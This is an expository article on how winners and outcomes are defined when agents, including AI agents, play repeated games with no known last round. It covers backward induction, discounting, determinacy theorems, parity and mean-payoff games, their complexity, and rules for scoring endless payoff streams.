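# How outcomes are defined when AI agents interact with no fixed endpoint

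## What it means for an interaction to have no fixed endpoint

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Much of it covers interactions that end, such as an auction or a hand of poker, after which the winner is clear. An interaction has no fixed endpoint when the participants never know in advance which round will be the last. Two shops may leave pricing programs to undercut each other every day for as long as both stay in business. Language models can exchange messages until an operator closes the session, and a simulated society of AI agents runs until somebody switches it off. It is not obvious what "the outcome" of such an interaction is, or what would count as winning.

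### The basic terms

An agent is anything that makes choices in the interaction. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses "AI agent" loosely for any decision-making system that can run on a computer, from a Python script to a large language model. A stage is one round of a repeated interaction. In each stage, every agent chooses an action, and each then receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that agent. The play is the whole sequence of moves that occurs, whether finite or endless. An agent's payoff stream is the sequence of payoffs it receives over the play, one per stage.

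A strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after every possible history, including histories that never occur. One example is Tit for Tat, in which an agent cooperates at the first stage and then copies whatever the other agent did last. The rule may involve chance. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, defines a strategy as a function that assigns each history probabilities over the available actions. This definition suits language models because their choices are partly random.

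An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. An interaction is zero-sum if one agent's gain is always the other's loss, as when two agents bet against each other.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of an interaction that is not zero-sum. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff of the agent who picks the row.

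| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single stage, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each.

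Now suppose the same two agents meet exactly 100 times, and both know it. At stage 100 there are no later stages to influence, so both defect. At stage 99 they foresee this and know that their choices won't change it, so they defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier stage. Each agent ends with 100 points instead of the 300 that steady cooperation would have given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this type 100 times in early 1950, and the two did not defect throughout. Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, already distinguished games with a fixed number of repetitions from games that repeat indefinitely. The distinction matters because backward induction must start from a last stage that the agents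 know about.

### Endless play, random endings and cut-offs

An interaction can lack such a stage for quite different reasons, and people often run them together.

In the purest case, the interaction never ends. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, conceded that an infinite planning horizon is unrealistic but adopted it as an approximation that keeps "end-points" out of the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual defence, that the infinite version fits a series of meetings in which the participants never have reason to think that the present one is their last. On this view, the model describes what the agents can expect about future meetings, regardless of how long their hardware will last.

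A second possibility is that the interaction ends at random. After each stage, another follows with a known continuation probability, δ. Stage 1 is certain, stage 2 happens with probability δ, stage 3 with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of stages is therefore 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). This is 4 stages when δ = 0.75 and 100 when δ = 0.99. As long as δ is below 1, the interaction is practically sure to end eventually, but the agents never reach a stage they know is the last.

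Theorists move freely between play that stops at random and endless play because a continuation probability has the same effect on an agent's calculations as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of each successive stage of endless play. Kovarik and colleagues note that any given strategies yield the same expected payoffs in both versions, but not the same spread of results. Suppose two agents always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, earning 3 points each per stage, and δ, the discount factor or continuation probability, is 0.75. In the endless version, each agent's discounted total is always 12. In the random version, each agent's total averages 12, but it is only 3 in the quarter of runs that stop after one stage, and it is sometimes 30 or more. This difference doesn't matter to an agent choosing a strategy to maximise its expected payoff, but it does matter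 to an observer who wants to know who won a particular run.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an objection to both models to the philosopher Gregory Kavka, which is that every real interaction has some upper bound. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot serve one customer more than a trillion times. If both parties know this, backward induction can start from the trillionth sale, and cooperation should collapse today. The reply is that a constant δ rules out any such bound, since even the trillionth stage has a minute chance of happening. If the continuation probability instead drops to zero at some stage, and the agents know all the probabilities from the start, they know which stage is last, so the interaction has a fixed end. Neither version captures the ordinary human position of knowing some bound but not the lowest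 one. The random-ending model requires more precise knowledge than shopkeepers have, though an AI agent whose instructions state δ comes fairly close to having it.

The remaining case is the most common one in work on AI. The interaction has no natural end, nobody announces a continuation probability, and an observer or organiser eventually imposes a cut-off. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, has had to address this explicitly. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), a paper on a standard software library for such training, separates termination, where the situation itself ends the episode, from truncation, where the episode could have continued but time ran out. The learning algorithm counts all future reward as zero after a termination, but after a truncation it uses an estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn. In the paper's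 example of a car race, a driver can cross the finish line on course for a crash if the race really ends there, because the crash never happens, but should drive as though the race will continue if only the recording stops at the line.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes two behaviours in a simulated robot that learns to hop. When the agent could see how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall over, which gained it a little extra distance. When the training procedure treated the time limit as only an interruption, an agent trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. Both examples involve a single agent, but with several agents, too, a cut-off that they know and care about is an ordinary last stage, and backward induction applies to it.

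Confusing these cases can reverse the interpretation of an experiment. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had language models play a 15-stage repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. The models saw the current stage number but had no information about when the game would end. In the first release of the paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun scored them against the backward-induction prediction for a game with a commonly known end. This made the cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95, which lasted through stage 15, look like a failure to reason strategically. They withdrew the comparison in the corrected version. Conditional cooperation can be equilibrium behaviour for agents that do not know the horizon and think it likely enough that the game will continue.

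A milder mismatch is almost unavoidable when testing a theorem about infinite play. Kang proves that agents which reason in a certain way eventually come close to equilibrium in infinitely repeated games, then tests the theory by simulating five repeated games. Any simulation has to stop after finitely many stages, but the theorem doesn't limit how many stages the agents may need, so a run in which they are still far from equilibrium at the cut-off would not contradict it.

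### Why there is no final score

When a game has a last stage, the obvious way to decide who won is to add up the points. This doesn't work when play never ends, because there is no final stage at which to add them up and because infinite totals can hide differences between agents. If one agent earns 1 point at every stage and another earns 2, both totals are infinite, even though the second agent is clearly doing better.

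The problem also affects an agent that isn't trying to beat anyone. Permanent mutual cooperation gives it 3, 3, 3, … and permanent mutual defection gives it 1, 1, 1, …. Both sums are infinite, so if only the total counts, the agent has no reason to prefer cooperation. In other cases the total doesn't exist, even as an infinite one. If two agents take turns winning one unit from each other, the first winner's running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so whether that agent is ahead or level depends on when someone checks.

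Comparison is still possible. In the example of the agents who earn 1 and 2 per stage, the gap between their running totals is 1 after one stage, 2 after two, and keeps growing. Rubinstein used a criterion based on such gaps, which ranks the stream 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1, 1, … without using the infinite sums. But he applied it to streams that the same agent might receive. Saying that one agent beats another also requires assuming that a unit of payoff means the same for both. The definition of equilibrium doesn't need this assumption, because it only compares what an agent gets with what that agent could have got. Deciding who won therefore requires stronger assumptions than deciding whether the agents are in equilibrium, and in games that are not zero-sum it may not be the more useful question.

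### Four kinds of answer to "who won?"

Suppose Tit for Tat plays forever against an agent that always defects. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and defects from then on, so the payoffs are 0, 1, 1, 1, … for Tit for Tat and 5, 1, 1, 1, … for the defector. Researchers have at least four ways of defining the outcome of this interaction, and these do not all give the same result.

One way to define the outcome is to set a winning condition on the whole play. This is common in computer science, where researchers often aim to show that a program keeps some property whatever its environment does. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, describes how researchers model this task as a zero-sum game between the system and its environment. In a win-or-lose game, every play is worth either 1 or 0 to a player. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) covers the two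 simplest kinds of condition. In a reachability game, one player wins if the play ever arrives at a target state, and in a safety game, one player wins if the play never enters a forbidden state. The reachability player wins as soon as the play reaches the target, but the safety player wins only over the whole play, however long it has avoided the forbidden state. If Tit for Tat's condition were that both agents cooperate at some stage, it would lose to the defector. An outcome of this kind is well defined if every possible play either meets the condition or fails it.

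Another approach computes a number from each payoff stream and compares the numbers. The average payoff per stage approaches 1 for both agents here, so they tie, whereas a discounted sum, which gives early stages more weight, puts the defector ahead. The rule must produce a number for every stream that could occur. The long-run average does not always do so, because running averages might not converge, and *Quantitative games with interval objectives* (2014) lists several definitions of it for this reason.

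In another tradition, the outcome is the pattern that behaviour settles into. For Tit for Tat and the defector, this is mutual defection from stage 2 onwards. Agents that learn as they play may never settle on fixed moves. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a game in which two agents, each always choosing the best reply to the other's past behaviour, end up cycling through the same six combinations of moves. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, build on a proposal to treat such stable outcomes as the "meaning" of the game, whether they are equilibria or something more complicated. An outcome defined this way need not include a winner. The definition requires a stated rule for how the agents adjust, and a pattern that nearby behaviour moves into and stays in.

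Finally, one can define the outcome by stopping play and checking which agents remain or which has the most points. An agent that always defects leads Tit for Tat by 5 points at every cut-off. Tit for Tat can never finish ahead of the agent it is playing, yet it came first in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the early 1980s, where scores were added up over many opponents. The stopping time can matter as much as the set of opponents. If one agent always defects and another always cooperates, each in a separate match against Tit for Tat, the defector has 5 points and the cooperator 3 after one stage. They have 6 each after two stages, and the cooperator leads from the third stage on. An outcome of this kind is well defined only once someone has fixed both the stopping rule and the measure used to rank the agents.

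## Theorems on games won or lost over an infinite play

A winning condition on the whole play determines which player wins each endless play, but not whether either player can guarantee a win. When two players take turns, one of them can guarantee a win in practically every case that arises outside set theory.

### Gale–Stewart games

David Gale and Frank Stewart gave the question its standard form in 1953. Two players, here called Eve and Adam, take turns naming a whole number, and each sees every number named so far. The game never ends, so a play is an infinite sequence such as 3, 0, 7, 7, 1, …. The rules fix a set W of such sequences in advance. Eve wins if the play is in W, and otherwise Adam wins.

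The game is determined if one of the two players, Eve or Adam, has a winning strategy, meaning one that wins whatever the other does. If Eve has no winning strategy, Adam can beat each of her strategies, but he may need a different reply for each. For the game to be determined, he must have a single strategy that beats them all.

Backward induction shows that a game with a fixed limit on the number of moves is determined. Gale and Stewart extended this to endless games in which any win for Eve is settled after finitely many moves, such as a game she wins if a 7 ever appears. Suppose Eve has no winning strategy at the start. Then none of her moves can give her one, and Adam always has a move that leaves her without one, since otherwise she would have had one already. If Adam keeps choosing such moves, the play never reaches a position where Eve has already won, so Adam wins.

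That argument fails for a condition such as "7 appears infinitely often", which no finite stage can settle. In 1975 Donald Martin proved that every game with a Borel winning set is determined, which covers this condition. The simplest Borel sets each consist of all plays that begin with a given finite sequence. The rest are built from these by repeatedly taking complements, countable unions and countable intersections.

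Some restriction on W is necessary. Gale and Stewart also constructed an undetermined game, using the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. There are as many strategies as plays, and the axiom makes it possible to list the strategies so that each has fewer predecessors than there are plays. Gale and Stewart go through this list in order. For each of Eve's strategies, they pick an unclaimed play that could occur when she uses it and award that play to Adam. For each of Adam's strategies, they pick one that could occur when he uses it and award it to Eve. An unclaimed play is always available because the opponent's free choices allow as many plays against any one strategy as there are in total, and the earlier steps have claimed fewer than that. Every strategy therefore loses at least one play, so neither player has a winning strategy.

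The set W produced this way has no usable description, and a practical winning condition needs one. "Visit the target infinitely often" means that for every stage there is a later stage at which the play is at the target. "The long-run average is at least 5" means that for every positive margin there is a stage after which the running average never falls below 5 by more than that margin. Any condition that combines "for every stage" and "for some stage" in this way, starting from facts that a finite part of the play can settle, is Borel. As long as two players move in turn and see each other's moves, someone who writes a rule for an endless contest is therefore very unlikely to write an undetermined one by accident.

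### Games on finite graphs

Martin's theorem guarantees that a winning strategy exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find one, and the strategy may depend on the whole history. Both difficulties shrink when the game has only finitely many situations. Computer scientists draw such a game as a graph, with a node for each situation and an arrow for each possible move. Each node belongs to one of the players. When a token is on a node, its owner chooses which arrow the token follows, and every node has at least one exit, so the play never gets stuck. These are the usual winning conditions:

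| Condition | Eve wins if |
|---|---|
| Reachability | the token arrives at a target node at some stage |
| Safety | the token never enters a forbidden node |
| Visit infinitely often | the token keeps returning to a target node forever |
| Parity | the highest label that recurs forever is even |
| Mean-payoff | the long-run average of the numbers on the arrows is at least 0 |

Reachability games are easy to solve by working backwards. The calculation starts with the set of target nodes and repeatedly adds each of Eve's nodes that has an exit into the set and each of Adam's nodes whose exits all lead into it, until nothing changes. Eve can force the token to the target from any node in the final set. If the token starts anywhere else, Adam can keep it away from the target, so the same calculation also solves safety games with the roles exchanged. For "visit infinitely often" games, one repeats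 the calculation, each time removing the targets from which Eve cannot force another visit.

Parity conditions are useful because they can rank recurring events. For example, nodes where a user makes a request can have the label 1, nodes where the system replies the label 2, and all other nodes the label 0. Eve, who plays the system, then wins if the system replies infinitely often or if the user makes only finitely many requests.

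A small example shows how such a game works. Nodes R and S have only one exit, so it doesn't matter who owns them.

| Node | Label | Who chooses | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | Adam | Q or R |
| Q | 0 | Eve | P or S |
| R | 2 | nobody | S |
| S | 1 | nobody | P |

Eve wins from every node by always moving from Q back to P. If Adam moves from P to R infinitely often, the highest recurring label is 2, the highest in the game. If he moves to R only finitely often, the token eventually alternates between P and Q, where the only label is 0. The highest recurring label is even in both cases. If Eve always moved from Q to S instead, Adam could win by sending the token round P, Q and S forever, which would make the highest recurring label 1.

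Her strategy needs no memory, because it depends only on where the token is. This holds for parity games in general: whichever player can win has a memoryless winning strategy. Ohlmann (2026), in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games*, credits the corresponding result for mean-payoff games to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. In those games, Eve tries to maximize the long-run average and Adam tries to minimize it. Once both have fixed memoryless strategies, the token ends up repeating a cycle forever, so the value of the game is the average of the numbers on one cycle. The value is therefore the same under two common definitions of the long-run average.

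Every parity game can be rewritten as a mean-payoff game. In a graph with n nodes, each label p becomes the number (−n)^p on the arrows leaving its node. In the example, labels 0, 1 and 2 become 1, −4 and 16. The cycle through P and Q averages 1, the cycle through P, R and S averages 13/3, and the cycle that Eve must avoid, through P, Q and S, averages −2/3. The powers grow so fast that the highest label on a cycle always determines the sign of its average. A method that solves all mean-payoff games would therefore solve all parity games, but nobody has found an equally efficient translation in the other direction.

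### Stopping at the first repeated node

Since the graph is finite, the token must revisit a node within n moves. Suppose the players stop there and score only the cycle just completed, so that Eve wins if its highest label is even. This finite game has the same winner as the infinite one.

Suppose Eve can guarantee that the first cycle is good for her, meaning that its highest label is even. In the endless game she follows the same strategy, and each time a cycle closes she deletes it from her record and continues as if the token had just reached that node for the first time. The endless play then consists of good cycles, apart from a remainder that never exceeds n nodes. From some stage on, no label appears that is higher than the highest one that recurs forever. That label is therefore the highest on infinitely many of the deleted cycles, so it must be even and Eve wins. If Eve cannot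 guarantee a good first cycle, Adam can guarantee a bad one, because the finite game is determined, and he wins the endless game by the same method. This proves, without Martin's theorem, that parity games on finite graphs are determined.

Whether a game that stops at the first repeated node has the same winner as endless play depends on which part of the play counts. *Lasso Games* (Żyndul, 2026) compares two rules for such games. When the game stops, the play forms a lasso, a path leading into a loop. Under one rule, only the loop counts, and the winner is the same as in endless play for parity and mean-payoff games. Under the other, the path into the loop also counts.

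Starting from S in the example, Adam can move from P to Q. If Eve moves back to P, the loop contains only zeros and she wins under the loop rule. Under the lasso rule Adam wins, because the label 1 at the starting node also counts. Eve would also lose by moving from Q to S, because the 1 would then be on the loop itself. In the mean-payoff version, the value from S is 1 in endless play but −2/3 under the lasso rule. The values differ because a finite opening has no effect on an endless average but counts fully in a total taken at the first repetition.

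The change also affects how hard it is to find the winner. Lasso parity games become easy because the highest label anywhere in the play now decides the outcome. A computer can find the winner in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. Lasso mean-payoff games become much harder. Żyndul proves that deciding whether Eve can get an average of at least 0 is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

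Some of the difficulty exists even without an opponent. In one of Żyndul's constructions, Eve makes every move. She loses n points on entering a graph with n nodes and gains 1 on each move after that, so she breaks even only if she visits every node before repeating any. Finding such a route is a classic hard problem. In endless play, the initial loss would not affect her average.

Memoryless play fails as well. In another construction, Adam makes a series of r left-or-right choices and then asks Eve about one of them. Sending the token to the node he passed through closes a cycle and gives her a total of 0, while sending it to the node he skipped makes it cross one more arrow, which leaves her 1 worse off. She must therefore remember all his choices, which takes 2^r memory states on a graph of 4r + 1 nodes. With ten choices, that is 1,024 states for 41 nodes.

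### Simultaneous moves and several winners

All of this assumes that the players move in turn. If they move at the same time, it is possible that neither can guarantee a win, even in a one-round game. Suppose Eve and Adam each show heads or tails, and Eve wins if they match. Whatever one player chooses, the other has a choice that beats it. But each can guarantee an even chance of winning by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

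In a Blackwell game, named after the statistician David Blackwell, two players choose simultaneously from finitely many actions at each stage, then see each other's choice, and play continues forever. In 1998 Martin proved that every such game with a Borel winning set has a value v, which is Eve's probability of winning. For any positive margin, however small, Eve has a randomised strategy that wins with probability at least v minus the margin, whatever Adam does, and Adam has one that limits her probability of winning to at most v plus the margin, whatever she does.

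The margin is sometimes unavoidable. In a standard example, Eve is hiding and wants to run home, and Adam has a single snowball. At each stage she hides or runs while he waits or throws. She loses if she runs as he throws. She gets home if she runs while he waits, and if he throws while she hides, she can then run home safely. Suppose she runs with probability 0.01 at each stage. If Adam ever throws, he hits her with probability 0.01, and if he never throws, she is practically certain to get home eventually. She can bring her chance of winning as close to 1 as she likes by running with a smaller probability. The value of the game is therefore 1, but no strategy achieves it. If she never runs, Adam can wait forever, and if she does run with some probability, he can throw at the first stage where she might.

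Each play of a Blackwell game still has a definite winner, but there is no longer a guarantee, before play starts, that one particular player will win.

With more than two players, or with two whose winning conditions overlap, there may not be exactly one winner. Suppose three programs share a printer, and each wins if it prints infinitely often. If they take turns, all three win, and if they block one another forever, none does. Determinacy has no direct counterpart here, because it depends on one player winning exactly when the other loses. We can still ask what one program can guarantee if the others combine against it, which is again a two-player game. Predicting what the programs will do requires a notion of equilibrium, and Brice notes that in mean-payoff games with several players, an equilibrium that remains one after every possible history may not exist.

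### How hard it is to find the winner

In a determined game, one player has a winning strategy from the start, but finding out which one can take a very long time. Trying every memoryless strategy is impractical on large graphs, since 100 nodes with two exits each allow 2^100 combinations.

Checking a proposed strategy is much easier. To check a memoryless strategy for Eve in a parity game, one deletes the exits she doesn't use and looks for a cycle whose highest label is odd. If the token cannot reach one, the strategy wins. A winning strategy for Adam can be checked in the same way, and it proves that Eve cannot win. The class NP contains problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and coNP contains those in which a "no" answer does. Parity and mean-payoff games are in both. Problems in both classes often turn out to have fast algorithms, which is one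 reason researchers kept looking for one that solves these games.

Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time (van der Heijden, 2025, *Attractors Is All You Need*). The earliest methods took exponential time, and somewhat faster ones followed in the 2000s. In 2017, Cristian Calude and four colleagues came much closer to polynomial time in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm runs in roughly n^(log₂ m + 6) time on a graph with n nodes and m different labels, so the exponent grows very slowly with the number of labels.

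Van der Heijden's November 2025 preprint claims to solve these games in polynomial time, with an algorithm that takes on the order of n²(n + e) steps, where e is the number of arrows. The algorithm uses attractors, which are sets of nodes from which one player can force the token to a target, as in the reachability calculation. They are unrelated to the patterns that learning agents settle into, which are also called attractors. However, the published procedure gives the wrong answer on the four-node game above.

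In van der Heijden's preprint, the lowest recurring label decides the winner, so the labels 0 and 2 must first be swapped, which doesn't change who wins. To find the nodes that Adam wins, the procedure starts with those that have odd labels, here only S, and finds that Adam can force the token to S from everywhere. It would then discard S if Eve could force the token from S to R, whose label outranks that of S. She can't, because Adam can move from P to Q instead. The procedure therefore keeps S and assigns all four nodes to Adam, although Eve wins from every one of them. Adam can force a return to S and can also avoid R, but he can't do both in the same play, because he can only force the return by going through R. The preprint's theorem that the player in question wins from the nodes found this way is therefore false as stated, and the claimed running time is for a procedure that doesn't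 solve parity games.

Later papers have not adopted the claim. In October 2026 Żyndul still gave membership in NP and coNP as the bound for parity games. *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules* (Disser, Loho and colleagues, 2025), published a month after the preprint, describes a narrower question about parity games as a prominent open problem. The question is whether strategy improvement, which starts with any memoryless strategy and keeps switching to better exits, has a rule for choosing the switches that always finishes in polynomial time. Ohlmann wrote in March 2026 that no deterministic algorithm for mean-payoff games was known to run even in subexponential time. That could be true even if parity games had a polynomial algorithm, since mean-payoff games are at least as hard.

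Another possible approach is linear programming, the problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025) recounts that solving a parity or mean-payoff game can be reduced to solving a linear program. But the numbers in this program can have exponentially many digits, and the older polynomial algorithms for linear programming take more steps as the number of digits grows.

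In November 2026 OpenAI resolved the long-standing question of whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, one in which the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on the length of the numbers. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls it one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Combined with the reduction, such an algorithm solves parity and mean-payoff games in a polynomial number of operations, if adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one operation however long they are. On a real computer, writing down a number with exponentially many digits takes exponential time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the games would also need a way to carry out those operations without writing the numbers out in full.

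## Ways of adding up an endless stream of payoffs

Mean-payoff games score an endless play by its long-run average payoff. Other common scoring rules can rank the same streams of payoffs differently. Suppose stream A gives 10 at the first stage and 1 at every later stage, while stream B gives 0 at the first stage and 2 at every later stage. An agent that cares mainly about the near future should prefer A, and a patient agent should prefer B. If one agent receives A, another receives B, and a unit of payoff means the same to both, the scoring rule also determines which agent does better.

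### Discounting and random endings

Let x₀ be the payoff at the first stage, x₁ the payoff at the second, and so on, so that x_t arrives after t earlier stages. The discounted average of the stream is

(1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …) = (1 − δ) Σ δ^t·x_t

where the sum runs over all stages and δ lies between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − δ makes the weights add up to 1, so a constant stream of 3s has a discounted average of 3 whatever δ is. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, scales payoffs this way so that games with different lengths or different values of δ are comparable. If the payoffs stay within fixed bounds, the sum always exists.

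The discounted average is 10(1 − δ) + δ, or 10 − 9δ, for stream A and 2δ for stream B. A's average is therefore higher only if δ is below 10/11, about 0.909.

A random ending with continuation probability δ leads to the same formula as discounting by δ. Play reaches stage t only if it continues t times, which has probability δ^t, so the payoff x_t adds δ^t·x_t to the expected total. Summing over all stages gives x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …, which is the discounted sum. Dividing it by the expected number of stages, 1/(1 − δ), gives the discounted average. If the agents also discount future payoffs, the two factors multiply, so an agent that discounts by 0.9 and faces a continuation probability of 0.8 behaves as if δ were 0.72.

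This proof assumes that the chance of continuing doesn't depend on what the agents do. If an operator is more likely to shut down an interaction that turns hostile, different strategies have different continuation probabilities, so no single δ applies to all of them.

The equivalence also holds only for expected totals. After n stages, A leads B by 11 − n points. If δ is exactly 10/11, the expected number of stages is 11, so the expected lead is zero. Yet A finishes ahead in about 61% of runs and B in only 35%, because most runs are short and B wins only the long ones, though by larger margins on average. When δ is 0.5, stream A has a discounted average of 5.5, but dividing each run's total by its length and then averaging over runs gives about 7.2, because half of the runs consist of a single stage worth 10.

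*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses a variant in which the interaction jumps back to its starting point, instead of stopping, with probability 1 − δ after each stage. Between two restarts, the expected total payoff equals the discounted sum, and the expected number of stages is 1/(1 − δ). The long-run average payoff per stage therefore equals the discounted average of the original interaction.

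### The limit average and overtaking

The limit average is the number that the running average (x₀ + x₁ + … + x_(n−1))/n approaches as n grows. It is 1 for stream A and 2 for stream B, so this criterion ranks B higher. Even a billion extra points at the start would leave A's limit average at 1, because H extra points add only H/n to the average after n stages, and H/n approaches 0. Rubinstein objected to the criterion because it ignores any finite stretch of time.

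He proposed the overtaking criterion instead. Stream x overtakes stream y if x's lead in running totals eventually stays above some positive number. In symbols, the lim inf of Σ(x_t − y_t) is greater than 0, where the lim inf is the highest level that a sequence eventually stays above, give or take any small margin. B's running total equals A's after 11 stages and its lead grows from then on, so B overtakes A. Unlike the limit average, the criterion ranks 10, 1, 1, 1, … above 1, 1, 1, 1, …, because the first stream keeps its lead of 9.

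However, overtaking cannot rank every pair. Consider the streams 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. Their running totals are:

| After stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The lead changes at every stage, so neither stream overtakes the other. Both have a limit average of 1. But the discounted average is always higher for the first stream, by (1 − δ)²/(1 + δ), which is about 0.00005 when δ is 0.99.

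One could try to rank the streams by that tiny margin. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, lists a "patient limit" criterion, which ranks x above y if x has the larger discounted sum for every δ close enough to 1. This criterion puts 2, 0, 2, 0, … first. Zame presents it as a rule under which the order of finitely many payoffs doesn't matter, but as written it ranks 1, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, …, so the order can matter. Requiring the discounted lead to stay above some positive number as δ approaches 1 would fix this but leave the two alternating streams unranked again.

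Overtaking also differs from the two averages in that no numerical score can reproduce its ranking. Rubinstein's proof compares, for each real number a, the constant stream a, a, a, … with the slightly better stream a + 1, a, a, …. The second stream would need a higher score, leaving a gap between the two scores. If b is larger than a, the constant stream b, b, b, … overtakes both of the streams for a, so the gap for b lies entirely above the gap for a. Every real number would therefore need its own gap, and each gap would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are fewer fractions than real numbers.

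### When the average never settles

The limit average is not always defined, because the running average might not approach a single value. Suppose two agents compete for 1 point at each stage and take turns winning blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … stages. The first agent wins stage 1, the second wins stages 2 and 3, the first wins stages 4 to 7, and so on.

| After stage | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
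| First agent's average | 1 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 |
| Second agent's average | 0 | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.667 | 0.323 | 0.667 |

Each new block is longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so it always moves the averages substantially. Both averages swing between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so an observer who chooses when to stop the contest can make either agent the winner.

The usual remedy is to score each agent by the lim inf of its running average, or by the lim sup, which is the lowest level that the average eventually stays below, again give or take any small margin. Both exist for every bounded stream. Here the lim inf is 1/3 and the lim sup is 2/3 for both agents, so they tie under either rule. But their scores add up to 2/3 under the lim inf and 4/3 under the lim sup, although the agents share exactly 1 point at every stage. An analyst who uses the lim inf assumes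 that each agent judges the play by its own bad periods, which come at different times for the two agents.

Discounting gives a definite answer for each δ. The first agent's discounted average is 1 − δ + δ³ − δ⁷ + δ¹⁵ − …, where the exponents are one less than the powers of 2. As δ approaches 1, this average doesn't converge either, but it swings only between about 0.497 and 0.503. The swings are narrower than with a cut-off because discounting reduces the weight of later stages gradually instead of dropping them all at once.

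For any bounded stream, the discounted average as δ approaches 1 and the running average as the stages accumulate either converge to the same number or both fail to converge. Mathematicians call results of this type Tauberian theorems. *One simple remark concerning the uniform value* (Khlopin, 2018) extends the link from streams to strategies. If the best achievable payoffs in a game converge at a common rate from all starting positions, a strategy is nearly optimal in every sufficiently long version of the game exactly when it is nearly optimal for every δ sufficiently close to 1. Whether these payoffs converge in zero-sum games is a separate question.

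### Why finite memory makes it settle

Agents with limited memory cannot produce the doubling blocks, because they would have to count higher and higher. Suppose two agents follow fixed, deterministic rules, one with m memory states and the other with n. Their current states determine their moves, and the states and moves together determine their next states. There are only mn possible pairs of states, so some pair must recur within the first mn + 1 stages. Play then repeats what followed that pair the first time. The agents therefore enter a cycle within mn stages, and the limit average is the average payoff over that cycle.

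Tit for Tat needs two memory states, one for each move the other agent may have made last, so two Tit for Tat agents have four possible pairs of states. If only one of them starts by defecting, they take turns defecting while the other cooperates. Each earns 0 and 5 alternately, for a limit average of 2.5.

If the agents randomise but still have finite memories, their pair of states forms a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact for a single agent in a finite environment. A finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The running average then converges with probability 1, so the limit average exists, though it may differ between runs if there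 is more than one such group.

Even then, the limit may depend on stages that nobody will ever observe. Suppose two copies of Tit for Tat begin by cooperating, but each move has a one-in-a-million chance of coming out wrong. Over endless play, they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four cells of the prisoner's dilemma, so each has a limit average of 2.25. But in a test of 1,000 stages, 99.8% of runs would contain no error, and in those runs both agents would average exactly 3. Two programs that count stages in 64 bits must also eventually cycle, because their memories are finite, but at a billion stages per second they could keep up the doubling blocks for more than 500 years.

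An agent with unbounded memory may never return to an earlier state, because it can base each move on a growing record of everything that has happened. Many learning rules keep such a record.

### One run and the average of many

Even when every run has a limit average, that average can differ from its expected value. Suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose their first move in the prisoner's dilemma, then cooperate forever if the moves matched and defect forever if they didn't. Each agent's limit average is 3 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, so no run produces the expected value of 2.

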